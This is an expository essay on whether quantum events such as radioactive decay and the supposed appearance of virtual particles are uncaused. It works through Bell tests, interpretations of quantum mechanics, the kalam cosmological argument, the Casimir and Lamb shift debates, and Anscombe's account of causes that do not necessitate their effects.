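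*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) reports a test on single electrons in two diamonds, held at stations 1,280 metres apart on a university campus in Delft. Light takes 4.27 microseconds to cover that distance. Each station selected its setting and finished measuring in less time than that, so even a signal at the speed of light could not have carried either station's setting to the other in time. To avoid the detection loophole, the team made each electron emit a photon and sent the photons to a third laboratory in between. A particular pattern of detections there showed that the electrons had become entangled. The team counted every round that followed this pattern, which occurred only a few times an hour.

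*Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons* (Giustina, Versteegh and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in the basement of the Hofburg castle in Vienna. The team detected more than three quarters of the photons, above the two thirds that their version of the inequality requires. *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits* (Storz, Schär and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in Zurich in which the team entangled two electrical circuits through a 30-metre pipe cooled to within a twentieth of a degree of absolute zero.

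| Test | Distance between stations | Rounds | Result | Highest probability of such a result under a local account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delft, electron spins | 1,280 m | 245 | *S* = 2.42 ± 0.20 | 0.039 |
| Vienna, photons | 58 m | about 3.5 billion | 0.00000727, where the local limit is 0 | 3.74 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Zurich, circuits | 30 m | over 1 million | *S* = 2.0747 ± 0.0033 | below 10⁻¹⁰⁸ |

The Zurich value of *S* is much closer to 2 than the Delft value, but it is stronger evidence because more rounds made its uncertainty far smaller. The Delft result alone would be unconvincing, since a local account could produce one like it about once in 25 attempts. Giustina and colleagues remark that doubts about the Vienna experiment would have to concern systematic or human error rather than statistics.

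Another loophole concerns the independence of the settings. The Vienna team used random number generators that were too far from the source for either to affect the other in time. As Giustina and colleagues admit, this closes the loophole only if the hidden variables originate with the particles. On 30 November 2016, about 100,000 volunteers supplied the choices of settings for the Big Bell Test, which *The road of quantum entanglement* (2026) describes. But human choices could also have causes in the distant past. *A strong loophole-free test of local realism* (2015), which reports another experiment with photons, states that no experiment can be free of every loophole. "Loophole-free" means that an experiment makes only a minimal set of assumptions.

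### What could still fix a decay

Several accounts of quantum mechanics are compatible with all these results, but they differ widely on what causes a particular nucleus to decay when it does.

David Bohm's theory of 1952, which develops an idea of Louis de Broglie's from 1927, is deterministic. Particles always have definite positions, and the quantum state is a real wave that guides them. In alpha decay, the alpha particle's starting position, together with the wave, fixes when it escapes. In simple models, particles that start closer to the edge of the nucleus get out earlier. The starting positions vary from one nucleus to the next in just the way the Born rule requires, and this yields the exponential law. Bohm's theory thus supplies a mechanism for the predetermined lifetimes of the statistical counterexample. Nobody can learn the starting position precisely enough to predict the decay.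 (Beta decay, which lead-212 undergoes, is harder to fit in, because the emitted electron does not exist beforehand. Physicists have extended the theory in several ways, and in some of these extensions new particles appear by chance.)

Bohm's theory is consistent with the Bell test results because it is not local. The motion of one entangled particle depends instantly on what happens to the other, at any distance. This fits awkwardly with relativity, which has no universal standard of "instantly", but people cannot use it to send messages because they cannot control the particles' starting positions. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) mentions a recent tunnelling experiment in which the physicists argued that the speeds they measured did not fit Bohm's theory. For ordinary measurements, however, the theory gives the same probabilities as standard quantum mechanics,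 so a result that agrees with standard quantum mechanics cannot easily refute it.

The many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, is deterministic without hidden variables. In it, the Schrödinger equation always applies and every possible result occurs. As the nucleus interacts with its surroundings, the universe divides into branches. In one the detector clicks at seven minutes past three, in another a minute later, and in others not at all that day. The earlier quantum state causes the whole collection of branches. No further cause selects one decay time, because every possible decay time occurs in some branch. *Bell's theorem* (Beck, 2026) lists among Bell's assumptions that each measurement has a single outcome, which is false in the many-worlds interpretation. The interpretation's main difficulty is explaining what a probability of one half means when both outcomes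 are certain to occur.

Spontaneous-collapse theories put chance into the basic laws by altering the Schrödinger equation so that a spread-out quantum state occasionally shrinks at random to a narrow region. In the best-known version, this happens to a single particle only once in some hundreds of millions of years. A detector contains so many entangled particles that one of them collapses almost at once, which makes the rest collapse too. For a decaying nucleus, the earlier state fixes only the probabilities. A random collapse with no sufficient cause, usually in the matter around the nucleus, then produces a definite result. Unlike Bohm's theory, these theories differ from standard quantum mechanics in some predictions, but no experiment has found the differences.

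The Copenhagen interpretation, which goes back to Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg, has several versions. In the usual one, a quantum system has no definite value for a property until someone measures it. On this view, a click requires a prepared nucleus and a detector, but nothing further explains when the click comes. Epistemic interpretations treat the quantum state as information or belief rather than a physical thing. In relational quantum mechanics, a related view, a system has a state only in relation to another system. Someone with an epistemic view can decline to say what causes a decay. De Raedt (2026) observes in *Simulating Quantum Physics Experiments One Event at a Time* that a programmer who wants individual clicks from the theory must add a random number generator from outside it. This fairly describes what the theory leaves out, but it does not show whether anything in nature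 determines individual outcomes.

Superdeterminism keeps local hidden causes but gives up the assumption that the measurement settings are independent of them. In the CHSH game, each of the best lists of instructions loses for one of the four combinations of settings. If the settings are independent of the lists, a pair of particles meets its losing combination 25% of the time. To produce the quantum score, something in the past would have to lower this to 14.6%, whether the settings came from a laser, a computer or 100,000 volunteers. On this view, the cause of a decay is the state of the universe long before it, which also fixed what the physicists would do.

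Critics of superdeterminism object that a link between the hidden cause and the choice of measurement settings would undermine experiments in general. In a drug trial, a random draw decides who gets the drug, and researchers assume that the draw has no link with the patients' health. If they could dismiss unwelcome results by supposing such a link, no trial would establish anything. A superdeterminist can reply that the link matters only in quantum experiments, but must then explain why it doesn't matter in others. No Bell test can exclude superdeterminism completely, because any method of choosing settings has a past in which the link could have arisen.

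Some physicists look for other explanations, such as a later measurement affecting the particles' earlier state. In October 2026, Catani and colleagues instead proposed dropping the assumption that the shared past must contain one complete list of answers to all four possible measurements, two of which nobody ever performs on a given pair. They replace this list with a web of partial records, each covering only some of the measurements. Their models are local and reach 2√2, but the ordinary rules for adding probabilities fail between measurements that nobody can perform together. The models also reach every value up to 4, so they do not yet explain why the values found in nature do not exceed 2√2.

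### Random numbers with a certificate

Whether a result was fixed in advance matters in practice for secret codes. A manufacturer could sell a "random number generator" that plays back a list stored at the factory. The list might pass every statistical test, but the manufacturer could still use it to read the customer's messages. *Quantum Random Number Generators* (Herrero-Collantes and Garcia-Escartin, 2016) therefore distinguishes between output that looks random and a process that is random. The first quantum generators used radioactive decay, and their users had to trust both the device and the physics.

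With a Bell test, a customer can do without trusting the device. The customer keeps two devices apart, gives them random settings and calculates *S*. A value above 2 shows that they are not just playing back lists. The size of the excess also limits how well an eavesdropper could guess the results. Suppose that the devices follow stored lists in most rounds and give unguessable results in a fraction *q* of them. Rounds from lists contribute at most 2 to *S*, and the others at most 4, which is the largest value that arithmetic allows. So *S* ≤ 2(1 − *q*) + 4*q*, and *q* must be at least (*S* − 2)/2. An eavesdropper who has the lists guesses right every time they are in use and half the time otherwise, which gives

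probability of a right guess ≤ 1 − (*S* − 2)/4

The limit is general because, in this set-up, any behaviour that does not allow signalling between the devices is equivalent to such a mixture. The limit is about 98% at the Zurich value of *S* and 79% at 2√2. If the eavesdropper must also obey quantum mechanics, it falls to 50% at 2√2, which is no better than tossing a coin. Even a small uncertainty per round is useful, because software can turn a long run of slightly unpredictable results into a shorter run of almost perfectly unpredictable ones.

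The certificate holds only if the devices do not communicate during a round or leak their results afterwards, and if the settings are independent of whatever is inside the devices. So the customer needs some randomness to begin with. Storz and colleagues therefore describe the process as expanding a random string or improving a poor source of randomness, which they note is impossible by purely classical means.

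The customer is guaranteed that nobody can predict the numbers, but something may still have determined them. If Bohm's theory is true, the particles' positions determined every result. A person who knew those positions could predict the numbers, but could also send signals faster than light, and the calculation behind the guarantee assumes that nobody can. If superdeterminism is true, the measurement settings are not independent of whatever determines the results, and the guarantee is void. In *Quantum Random Number Generators*, Galvão, de Lima and colleagues (2026) take Bell's theorem and related results to indicate that quantum randomness is more than human ignorance. They may be right, but Bell's theorem does not rule out Bohm's theory, so their conclusion requires a further argument against it.

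### How physicists divide

In 2025 the journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers who had recently published on quantum mechanics, and also invited those attending a centenary meeting. Gibney reports the answers of the 1,101 who took part:

| Favoured interpretation | Share | Does anything earlier fix when a nucleus decays? |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | No |
| Epistemic | 17% | Usually left open or denied |
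| Many worlds | 15% | The earlier state fixes all the branches, and every possible time occurs |
| Bohm–de Broglie | 7% | Yes, at least for alpha decay |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% | No, only the probabilities |
| Relational | 4% | No |
| Superdeterminism | 1% | Yes |
| Backward causation | under 1% | Depends on the theory |

The remaining respondents gave some other answer, chose none or saw no need for an interpretation. The three deterministic views (many worlds, Bohm's theory and superdeterminism) together attracted about 23%. Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite view was correct, and the others considered it merely adequate or useful. Asked whether measuring one entangled particle really influences the other at a distance, 39% said yes. Support for Copenhagen fell to 20% among those who had done research on the foundations of quantum mechanics or in philosophy. About 7% of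 those invited replied, so the shares are only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

### What the tests exclude

Bell tests do not directly address the decay time of a single nucleus, because they require two measuring stations and a choice of settings. A local hidden cause that governed only nuclear decay would be consistent with every experiment so far. The case against it is indirect. Quantum mechanics describes decaying nuclei and entangled particles with the same equation and the same Born rule, and any hidden-variable theory with the same scope would have to violate locality or the independence of measurement settings from the hidden variables. No evidence supports a special mechanism for nuclei alone.

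Physics therefore supports a conditional claim. If experimenters' settings are independent of the hidden variables, and each measurement has a single result, then no local hidden cause explains the results on entangled particles, either by fixing them or by fixing only their probabilities. Experiments have not settled whether a non-local cause fixes these results and the moments of decay. In *Nature*'s survey, 58% of researchers expected experiments to help choose between the interpretations. That is a reasonable hope for spontaneous collapse, but further confirmation of the standard predictions would not favour either Bohm's theory or Copenhagen over the other.

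## Whether virtual particles are uncaused events

Popular accounts of physics often describe empty space as full of "virtual particles", which appear in pairs out of nothing, exist for a moment on borrowed energy and then vanish. This is a more striking example than radioactive decay, because a decay needs a nucleus and virtual particles, in these accounts, need nothing. Uncaused events would then be happening everywhere all the time.

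### The kalam argument

Philosophers of religion have debated this example because it bears on the kalam cosmological argument, which takes its name from a tradition of medieval Islamic theology:

1. Everything that begins to exist has a cause.
2. The universe began to exist.
3. So the universe has a cause.

The Persian theologian al-Ghazali gave a version of the kalam cosmological argument, and the American philosopher William Lane Craig revived it in a 1979 book. Its first premise is that whatever begins to exist has a cause. This is narrower than the principle of sufficient reason, which demands an explanation even for things that never began. The philosopher Quentin Smith objected that virtual particles begin to exist without a cause, which would make the premise false. The physicist Lawrence Krauss has proposed that the whole universe began as a fluctuation of the vacuum, which he equates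 with "nothing". He argues that this needs no net energy, because the negative energy of gravity cancels the positive energy of matter.

Craig replies that the vacuum is not nothing. In quantum field theory, which treats particles as ripples in fields, the vacuum is the lowest-energy state of those fields, and it obeys physical laws. A particle that appeared in it would therefore depend on many physically necessary conditions, even if they were not sufficient together. Craig would call its appearance spontaneous but not uncaused, because by "uncaused" he means having neither sufficient nor necessary conditions. The philosopher Wes Morriston has asked whether necessary conditions alone amount to a cause.

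Craig and Smith argue about how to describe the appearance of a particle in empty space, which is a separate question from whether quantum field theory contains such appearances at all.

### Internal lines

Physicists who collide particles want to know how probable each outcome is. By the Born rule, they need the amplitude for the incoming particles to turn into a given set of outgoing ones. They can rarely calculate it exactly, so they expand it as a series. For collisions between electrically charged particles, it has the form

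*M* = α*a*₁ + α²*a*₂ + α³*a*₃ + …

where α, the fine-structure constant, is about 1/137 and measures the strength of the electromagnetic force. Each further term is usually much smaller than the one before, so a few terms can give an accurate answer. (The complete series does not add up to a finite number, so physicists have to stop somewhere.)

The terms are complicated integrals, and in the late 1940s Richard Feynman introduced diagrams as a shorthand for them. A line that enters or leaves a diagram stands for a particle that experimenters send in or could detect. An internal line, which joins two points inside the diagram, stands for a factor in the integral. Apart from details of spin, this factor is proportional to

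1/(*E*² − *p*²*c*² − *m*²*c*⁴)

where *E* is energy, *p* momentum, *m* mass and *c* the speed of light. A freely moving particle satisfies *E*² = *p*²*c*² + *m*²*c*⁴. An internal line need not, and "virtual particle" is a name for an internal line.

Suppose, for example, that an electron and a positron, its positively charged antiparticle, collide head-on, each with energy *E*, and bounce apart. The first term of the series has two diagrams. In the annihilation diagram, the electron and positron lines join into a single photon line, which then splits into a new electron and positron. That photon line has energy 2*E* and no momentum, whereas a real photon of energy 2*E* would have momentum 2*E*/*c*. In the exchange diagram, a photon line between the two particles transfers momentum but no energy, which no real photon could do. Energy balances exactly at every point of both diagrams, so no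 energy needs to be borrowed.

*Approximations that matter* (Cangiotti, Arioli and Valente, 2025) gives the formula for the rate at which particles fly off at each angle. At a right angle and high energy, the rate is 4.5 in suitable units. The exchange diagram alone would give 5, and the annihilation diagram alone 0.5. If an exchange took place in some collisions and an annihilation in the rest, the total would be 5.5. The formula gives 1 less because physicists add the diagrams' amplitudes before squaring, which produces a further term, here −1, that belongs to neither diagram. Measurements at Stanford in the 1970s agreed with the full formula. The two diagrams therefore do not depict two kinds of event, one of which happens in each collision.

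The philosopher Michael Redhead compared the terms of the series to the harmonics of a violin string. A mathematician can write the string's motion as a sum of harmonics, but the string makes only one motion.

The mathematician Neumaier (2016) draws a stronger conclusion in *Learn the Physics of Virtual Particles in Quantum Mechanics*. In quantum field theory, a system's state determines the probability of finding a particle in a given place. The theory has states for particles that satisfy the energy–momentum relation, but none for internal lines. In a sequel, *Top Misconceptions about Virtual Particles* (2016), Neumaier infers that a virtual particle has no position, lifetime or probability of appearing anywhere. On this view, to ask what caused a virtual particle to appear at a particular time is to ask about an event that the theory does not contain.

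### Borrowed energy

In *Are virtual particles really constantly popping in and out of existence?*, the physicist Kane gives the popular explanation of how virtual particles could exist, which is that quantum theory permits "temporary violations of conservation of energy", so one particle can briefly become a pair of heavier ones. The usual justification is an uncertainty relation between energy and time, which supposedly lets a system gain extra energy as long as it loses it again quickly.

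Cangiotti and colleagues defend the reality of virtual particles but reject this use of the relation. Uncertainty relations hold between measurable properties of a system, such as position and momentum, and the time on a laboratory clock is not such a property. Versions of the energy–time relation also hold in ordinary quantum mechanics, which has no virtual particles, so the relation can hardly create them.

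The apparent energy debt depends on the method of calculation. In Feynman's method, energy balances everywhere, but the internal lines have the wrong masses. An alternative method keeps the normal masses, but energy doesn't balance at intermediate steps. Both methods give the same probabilities for anything an experimenter can detect, and in both the outgoing particles have exactly as much energy as the incoming ones. In Physics Forums' *Explore The Vacuum Fluctuation Myth in Quantum Theory*, Neumaier suggests that the story arose when physicists trying to explain their work to the public read the lines in the diagrams as paths of particles, then needed a source for the particles' energy and found one in the vacuum.

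### A spread that never changes

The vacuum does have what physicists call fluctuations, and an oscillator shows what they are. Take a weight of mass *m* on a spring, with angular frequency ω (2π times the number of swings per second). In Newton's physics, its lowest energy is zero, when it sits motionless at the midpoint. Heisenberg's uncertainty relation forbids this. Its exact form is Δ*x*Δ*p* ≥ ħ/2, where Δ*x* is the spread in position and Δ*p* the spread in momentum, so a narrower spread in position means more energy of motion. If both averages are zero, the average energy is at least

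ħ²/(8*m*(Δ*x*)²) + ½*m*ω²(Δ*x*)²

The first part shrinks as Δ*x* grows, and the second part grows. Their sum is smallest when (Δ*x*)² = ħ/(2*m*ω), where it equals ½ħω. In its lowest-energy state, or ground state, the oscillator therefore has

mean position = 0, mean square position = ħ/(2*m*ω)

For a one-gram weight that swings once a second, the spread is about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, roughly a tenth of the radius of a proton.

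In the ground state, the probability of finding the weight in a given place is the same at every moment, and so is every other probability. The state changes with time only through a factor exp(−iωt/2), which has size 1 and drops out when the Born rule squares the amplitude's size. The word "fluctuation" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the weight is trembling. The weight's energy is exactly ½ħω, the zero-point energy, with no spread.

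To observe the spread, a physicist could prepare a thousand such oscillators and measure the position of each one once. The results would scatter around zero. Each result is an event, and on the usual interpretation nothing beforehand determines what it will be, but it occurs because somebody makes a measurement. An oscillator that nobody measures does not run through the possible results, just as a coin that has an even chance of landing heads when tossed does not keep landing heads and tails while it sits in a drawer.

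The electromagnetic field behaves like a large collection of oscillators, one for each wave pattern, and in the vacuum all of them are in their ground states. Measurements of the field's strength would scatter around zero, but Neumaier points out that the number of photons is exactly zero everywhere for a field without interactions. When physicists describe the vacuum of an interacting theory in terms of the non-interacting one, it is a mixture of different particle numbers. This mixture does not change with time, so no particles appear or disappear.

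An interpretation of quantum mechanics can add motion that the quantum state lacks. In Bohm's theory, a particle in an oscillator's ground state stays still, but in the stochastic mechanics that Edward Nelson proposed in 1966, it jitters at random. Someone who accepts Nelson's theory can therefore say that undetermined changes occur in a ground state. The measured spread does not favor his theory, since the others predict the same spread.

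### The Casimir force

Defenders of a busy vacuum most often cite the force that the Dutch physicist Hendrik Casimir predicted in 1948. Two parallel metal plates a distance *d* apart attract each other, even if they have no electric charge and nothing lies between them. The force on each unit of area is

*F* = −π²ħ*c*/(240*d*⁴)

where the minus sign means attraction. At half a thousandth of a millimetre this is about 0.02 pascals, or the weight of a fifth of a milligram on each square centimetre. Experiments have confirmed the formula to about 1%.

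The textbook derivation of the Casimir effect uses zero-point energy. Only certain wave patterns fit between the plates, and each has a zero-point energy of ½ħω. The total energy therefore depends on the distance between the plates, which produces a force on them. Steven Weinberg wrote that the effect demonstrates "the reality of zero-point energies".

The physicist Jaffe, in *The Casimir Effect and the Quantum Vacuum*, denies that the Casimir force between metal plates shows that vacuum fluctuations are real. The standard formula for the force assumes plates that conduct perfectly, and real metals conduct because they contain charged electrons. The force therefore depends on the fine-structure constant, α, which measures the strength of the electromagnetic interaction. If α were smaller, the plates would become more transparent, and at α = 0 the force would vanish. The formula is the limit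 for very large α, so it contains no electric charge and nothing about the metal, which makes the force look like a property of empty space. For copper plates half a micrometre apart, the formula works as long as α is well above 0.00001. The actual value is about 0.007, so the dependence on charge is easy to miss.

Jaffe therefore treats the force as one between the charges and currents in the two plates. It is a long-distance version of the van der Waals force, the weak attraction between neutral molecules. Casimir had started with the molecular problem, working with Dirk Polder. They calculated the force between two distant molecules by ordinary methods, without mentioning the vacuum, and found a surprisingly simple answer. Casimir recalled that when he told Niels Bohr about it, "Bohr mumbled something about zero-point energy" (quoted in *Canonical quantization of elementary fields*, 2015).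 Bohr's remark led Casimir to the shorter derivation.

Jaffe calculates a one-dimensional example to show that the two approaches agree. In this example, a field interacts with matter at two points, and *g* is the strength of the interaction. The calculation uses only diagrams with external lines, which do not involve the vacuum's energy. The force is zero when *g* is zero and grows as *g*² when *g* is small. As *g* becomes very large, the force approaches the value that the zero-point method gives.

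Some physicists disagree with Jaffe. *From Ramanujan to renormalization* (2021) quotes the experimenter Steve Lamoreaux's objection that van der Waals forces always attract, whereas the direction of a Casimir force depends on the shape of the objects. It also mentions a calculation by Ricardo Cavalcanti that yields only attraction. Jaffe doubts that physicists can eliminate zero-point energy from all of quantum field theory, and claims only that no known phenomenon demonstrates it.

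Even if Weinberg was right, the Casimir force would not be an uncaused event. It is a steady pull that depends on the plates, and an experimenter who pushes them closer together strengthens it by a calculable amount.

### The Lamb shift

In 1947 Willis Lamb and Robert Retherford found a slight difference between two energy levels of hydrogen that the theory of the time predicted to be equal. Kane attributes this difference, called the Lamb shift, to virtual electrons and positrons, which the photons that bind the atom briefly turn into. These pairs are only a small part of the standard explanation. Expressed as a frequency, the shift is about 1,058 megahertz, and the diagrams with electron–positron pairs contribute about −27 megahertz. Most of the rest comes from the electron's interaction with the electromagnetic field.

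In one common picture, the field's vacuum fluctuations shake the electron, which blurs its position and weakens the pull of the nucleus. *Canonical quantization of elementary fields* objects that physicists can also calculate the shift by standard methods that don't involve zero-point oscillations. In either description, the shift is the same in every hydrogen atom at every moment, so it is a fixed property, like the electron's mass, rather than an event.

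Kane's better example is the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. In the early 1990s, physicists at the CERN laboratory near Geneva measured the properties of the Z boson, a carrier of the weak nuclear force, very precisely. The results differed a little from a calculation that left out the top quark, and the difference indicated what the top quark's mass should be. A few years later, physicists at Fermilab near Chicago detected top quarks and found a mass that agreed. So terms with internal top-quark lines contain real information about the world. But they describe a constant influence of the top-quark field on the Z boson, and the agreement would be the same if no top quark had ever appeared inside a Z boson.

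### Light from an excited atom

Spontaneous emission does involve events, since an atom with extra energy eventually emits a photon. On the usual interpretation, nothing determines when. Some physicists have said that vacuum fluctuations trigger the emission, which would make it a response to an existing disturbance.

The equations do not single out the vacuum field as the trigger for an atom's emission. The field at the atom is the sum of the vacuum field, which would be present without the atom, and the field the atom itself radiates. To find the emission rate, physicists multiply quantities that describe the atom by quantities that describe the field. In quantum mechanics, the order of multiplication can matter. Here it makes no difference for the total field but does for either part alone, so the total rate is the same in any order while each part's share changes. In one order, the atom's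 own field accounts for the whole rate. In the symmetrical order, which averages the two possible orders, each part accounts for half.

In 1982 Jean Dalibard, Jacques Dupont-Roc and Claude Cohen-Tannoudji argued for the symmetrical order, because only then does each share correspond to something physicists could in principle measure. Their choice also explains why an atom in its ground state does not absorb energy from the vacuum, because the two shares are then equal and opposite. But even on their account, the vacuum field does not surge before an emission. Its spread is constant, and the field helps determine the rate of emission but not its moment, like the barrier around an alpha particle.

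The rate of spontaneous emission has causes that people can manipulate. In 1985 Randall Hulet, Eric Hilfer and Daniel Kleppner sent excited caesium atoms between two metal plates that were too close together for the kind of wave the atoms emit to fit between them. The lifetime of the excited state increased at least twentyfold. Borsboom argues that no quantum event is truly spontaneous on the Copenhagen interpretation, though some are in spontaneous-collapse theories. Whether or not that is right, the photon that leaves the atom is a real particle that a detector can register. Spontaneous emission therefore belongs with radioactive decay, and virtual particles do not strengthen the case that it is uncaused.

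### Experiments that look at the vacuum

In 2015 physicists at the University of Konstanz reported that they had sampled the vacuum field directly. They sent extremely short laser pulses through a crystal in which an electric field alters the polarisation of light, and found slightly more scatter in the results than the pulses' own noise would produce. In *Learn About Vacuum Fluctuations in Experimental Practice*, published on Physics Forums, Neumaier criticises a claim to have observed vacuum fluctuations. The Konstanz team's extra scatter is evidence of a spread, which is a legitimate thing to measure, but the sequence in their data is the sequence of laser pulses they sent.

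A newer result from the STAR collaboration, which studies collisions at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, concerns the lambda, a short-lived particle that contains a strange quark. Quarks are the constituents of protons and similar particles, and in these collisions a new strange quark always forms together with a strange antiquark. *Spin Correlations of ΛΛ̄ Pairs as a Probe of Quark-Antiquark Pair Production* (Ellis and Hwang, 2011) argues that a lambda's spin should partly reflect the spin of its strange quark, and that physicists can infer the lambda's spin from the direction of the proton it emits when it decays. By comparing lambdas with antilambdas, they can learn how the spins of the quark and antiquark were aligned when they formed. *Measurement of Λ hyperon spin-spin correlations in p+p collisions* (Vanek, 2023) described how STAR could do this with proton-proton collisions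 it recorded in 2012.

The team found a correlation of 0.181 between lambdas and antilambdas that emerged close together, which is more than four times the combined uncertainty. *Exact flavor conservation at the quark level in causal clusters* (2026) gives a maximum of one third, for pairs whose spins all started out parallel and passed completely to the lambdas. Pairs that emerged far apart showed no correlation.

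One explanation is that the quarks came from the vacuum. The vacuum of the strong nuclear force contains a constant background of quark–antiquark pairs, and according to *Spin-spin correlations in ΛΛ̄ pair production at the SPD experiment at NICA* (2026), a pair with the vacuum's properties must have parallel spins. A pair that comes from a gluon, the carrier of the strong force, must also have parallel spins, so parallel spins alone cannot show whether the quarks came from the vacuum or from a gluon. *Hyperon spin correlation in high-energy heavy-ion collisions* (2025) attributes the STAR result mainly to gluons.

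Even if the vacuum explanation is correct, the quarks appeared only because two protons collided at 200 billion electronvolts, which supplied the energy for everything that came out. Whether a particular collision produced a lambda and an antilambda may have been a matter of chance, as other quantum outcomes are. Nobody has seen such a pair emerge from an undisturbed vacuum.

### Are virtual particles real?

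The case so far against particles popping into existence treats virtual particles as parts of a calculation. Jaeger (2019), in *Are Virtual Particles Less Real?*, argues that they are as real as other particles. A photon from a distant galaxy that is absorbed in an astronomer's eye is an external line if the calculation stops before the eye and an internal line if it includes the eye. Extending the diagram cannot make the photon less real. Its energy and momentum almost exactly satisfy the relation for a free particle, and in general the mismatch shrinks with the distance travelled.

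Jaeger also answers the philosopher Robert Weingard, who concluded that virtual particles do not exist because the diagrams for a single collision contain different numbers and kinds of them, so there is no fact about how many there were. Jaeger replies that ordinary quantum systems also lack definite values for many properties before measurement, and few people conclude that electrons do not exist. This shows that an indefinite number is not enough to refute virtual particles, but not that a line in one diagram is a separate thing. The electron–positron collision is a reason to think it is not, because the rates for the separate diagrams do not add up to the total rate.

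Cangiotti and colleagues defend the more cautious position that virtual particles are real as carriers of the interaction between fields, but are not particles. They use an indispensability argument, which holds that people should believe in whatever the best scientific explanations require. The external lines of a Feynman diagram represent particles that never interact, which is an idealisation, since the collision happens only because they do interact. The internal lines supply the interaction, and without them the predictions fail.

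In *Virtual Particles*, the physicist Strassler (2011) describes a real particle as a regular ripple in a field, which can travel on its own, and a virtual particle as a more general disturbance. The line that represents a virtual particle in a Feynman diagram is just a mathematical device for calculating the disturbance's effects. In a longer article, Strassler compares a real particle to a child's swing moving freely and a virtual one to the jerky motion of a swing that someone keeps shoving. When two electrons disturb the electromagnetic field between them, the disturbance pushes them apart and dies away once its cause is gone.

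Physicists can also calculate many of these effects without internal lines, by dividing space and time into a grid and simulating the fields on a computer. Strassler compares the diagrams to an integral that gives the area under a curve. The area is real, but it can be calculated in other ways. The existence of other methods weakens the indispensability argument for the lines, but not for the interaction between fields, which Neumaier accepts has physical effects.

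Smith's objection depends on virtual particles appearing without a cause, and the realists do not describe any that do. The photon in Jaeger's example comes from a star, the carriers that Cangiotti and colleagues describe exist where fields interact, and the disturbances Strassler describes are caused by nearby particles. If Neumaier is right instead that virtual particles are not real, they never appear, so there is no event to explain.

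### What remains of the objection

Critics of the kalam argument have better examples than virtual particles. The photon that an excited atom emits and the electron that a nucleus emits in beta decay both begin to exist, and on the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when. Craig exaggerates when he responds that most of the rival interpretations are fully deterministic, but some are, and experiments have not ruled those out.

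Craig's other reply is that such particles have necessary conditions. If a necessary condition is enough for a cause, the photon has a cause and the first premise of the kalam argument survives, but the conclusion is only that the universe had some necessary condition. That is much weaker than the claim Craig goes on to defend, that the universe had a personal creator. If "cause" means sufficient cause, the conclusion is stronger, but the premise is false on any interpretation in which the moment of emission is a matter of chance.

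Krauss's proposal has a similar difficulty. A vacuum with a quantum state, governed by laws that give it some probability of producing a universe, is not nothing. It would be related to the universe roughly as an excited atom is related to the photon it emits, and whether the atom causes the photon depends on whether something can be a cause without guaranteeing its effect.

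## Causes that do not guarantee their effects

In her 1971 Cambridge lecture *Causality and Determination*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that a cause need not guarantee its effect. Sosa and Tooley (1993) reprint the lecture in their anthology *Causation*.

### Anscombe's case

Anscombe questioned an assumption she found in philosophers as different as Spinoza, Hume and Kant. They assumed that if an effect follows in one case but not in another that looks the same, the two cases must differ in some relevant way. She agreed that looking for such a difference is often a good rule for investigators, but saw no reason to assume in advance that one always exists.

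In one of her examples, someone catches a contagious disease after a single contact with a person who has it. People conclude that the contact was the cause. Yet if the patient had asked a doctor beforehand whether the illness would follow, the doctor could usually have said only "maybe". People can therefore know a cause without knowing whether it made its effect inevitable.

According to Anscombe, people who know what caused an effect know where it came from. In her view, causality consists in "the derivativeness of an effect from its causes". A child comes from its parents, although nothing guarantees that two people will have a child. If A came from B, it may also be true that B had to produce A, or that things like B always produce things like A, but these would be further facts.

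Anscombe also warned against the phrase "sufficient condition". Philosophers define it so that an event always follows its sufficient conditions. But "sufficient" sounds like "enough", and there can be enough to make something happen and yet it doesn't happen. From the moment it forms, a lead-212 nucleus has everything it needs to decay, but it may still last for days.

She called a cause necessitating if it is certain to produce its effect unless something prevents it. Her example is rabies, which is certain to kill if untreated. A non-necessitating cause can fail to produce its effect even if nothing interferes. Her example, taken from Richard Feynman, is a bomb connected to a Geiger counter so that it will explode if the counter registers a certain reading. The counter is placed near radioactive material in such a way that it may or may not register that reading. If the bomb explodes,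 nobody will doubt what caused the explosion, though nothing determined beforehand that it would happen.

The bomb example also counters the view that chance occurs in atoms but makes no difference to larger things. Whether the bomb explodes depends on a few undetermined emissions, whereas the glow of a luminous watch dial comes from so many undetermined flashes that their total is practically constant.

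### How far the arguments reach

Someone who believes that causes necessitate their effects can reply that the contact was only part of the cause of the infection. Other factors included how long and how close the contact was, how old the patient was and whether the patient had been vaccinated. On this view, all such factors together guaranteed the illness, and the doctor merely didn't know all of them. Anscombe answered that nobody has shown that there is always a set of factors that guarantees the effect, and that people know what they mean by calling the contact the cause without settling that question.

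In *What does causality have to do with necessity?*, Steward (2022) finds this answer inconclusive. As Anscombe admitted, people can know about a thing without understanding what it consists in. Chemists worked with valency, the capacity of an atom to combine with others, before they had a clear account of it. Causation could likewise involve necessity, even if people recognise causes without knowing that it does.

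Steward also has doubts about derivation, because "derives from" may be little more than another way of saying "is caused by". Necessity might even explain derivation, since an effect that had to follow from certain conditions seems to derive from them. *Causality and determination, powers and agency* (Mulder, Müller and colleagues, 2022) reports a related criticism by the philosopher Anselm Müller, who argues that people have no prior idea of derivation that could explain the idea of a cause.

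Steward thinks Anscombe's best argument may be the one about exceptions. Donald Davidson, in another paper in the anthology, held that whenever one event causes another, some strict law covers the two, even if nobody knows which law. But the rules people can state have exceptions. A substance may not ignite at its ignition temperature if it is damp or short of oxygen, or if somebody throws a wet towel over it. Nobody can list every possible interference, but chemists know that if the substance fails to ignite, something must have stopped it. A defender of necessity could replace the list with a description of the whole state of the world just beforehand. Steward allows that such a description might guarantee the effect, but the familiar regularities are no evidence that it does.

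Anscombe made a similar point about a ball that bounces off many others before it drops into one of a row of pipes. Small errors multiply at each collision, so calculating where the ball will end up might require measurements at a scale where Newton's mechanics no longer holds. Steward thinks this undermines the usual reason for calling the result determined, but she doesn't take it to show that the result was undetermined. Overall, she concludes that people have no grounds for thinking that causes must necessitate their effects, though it remains possible that they do.

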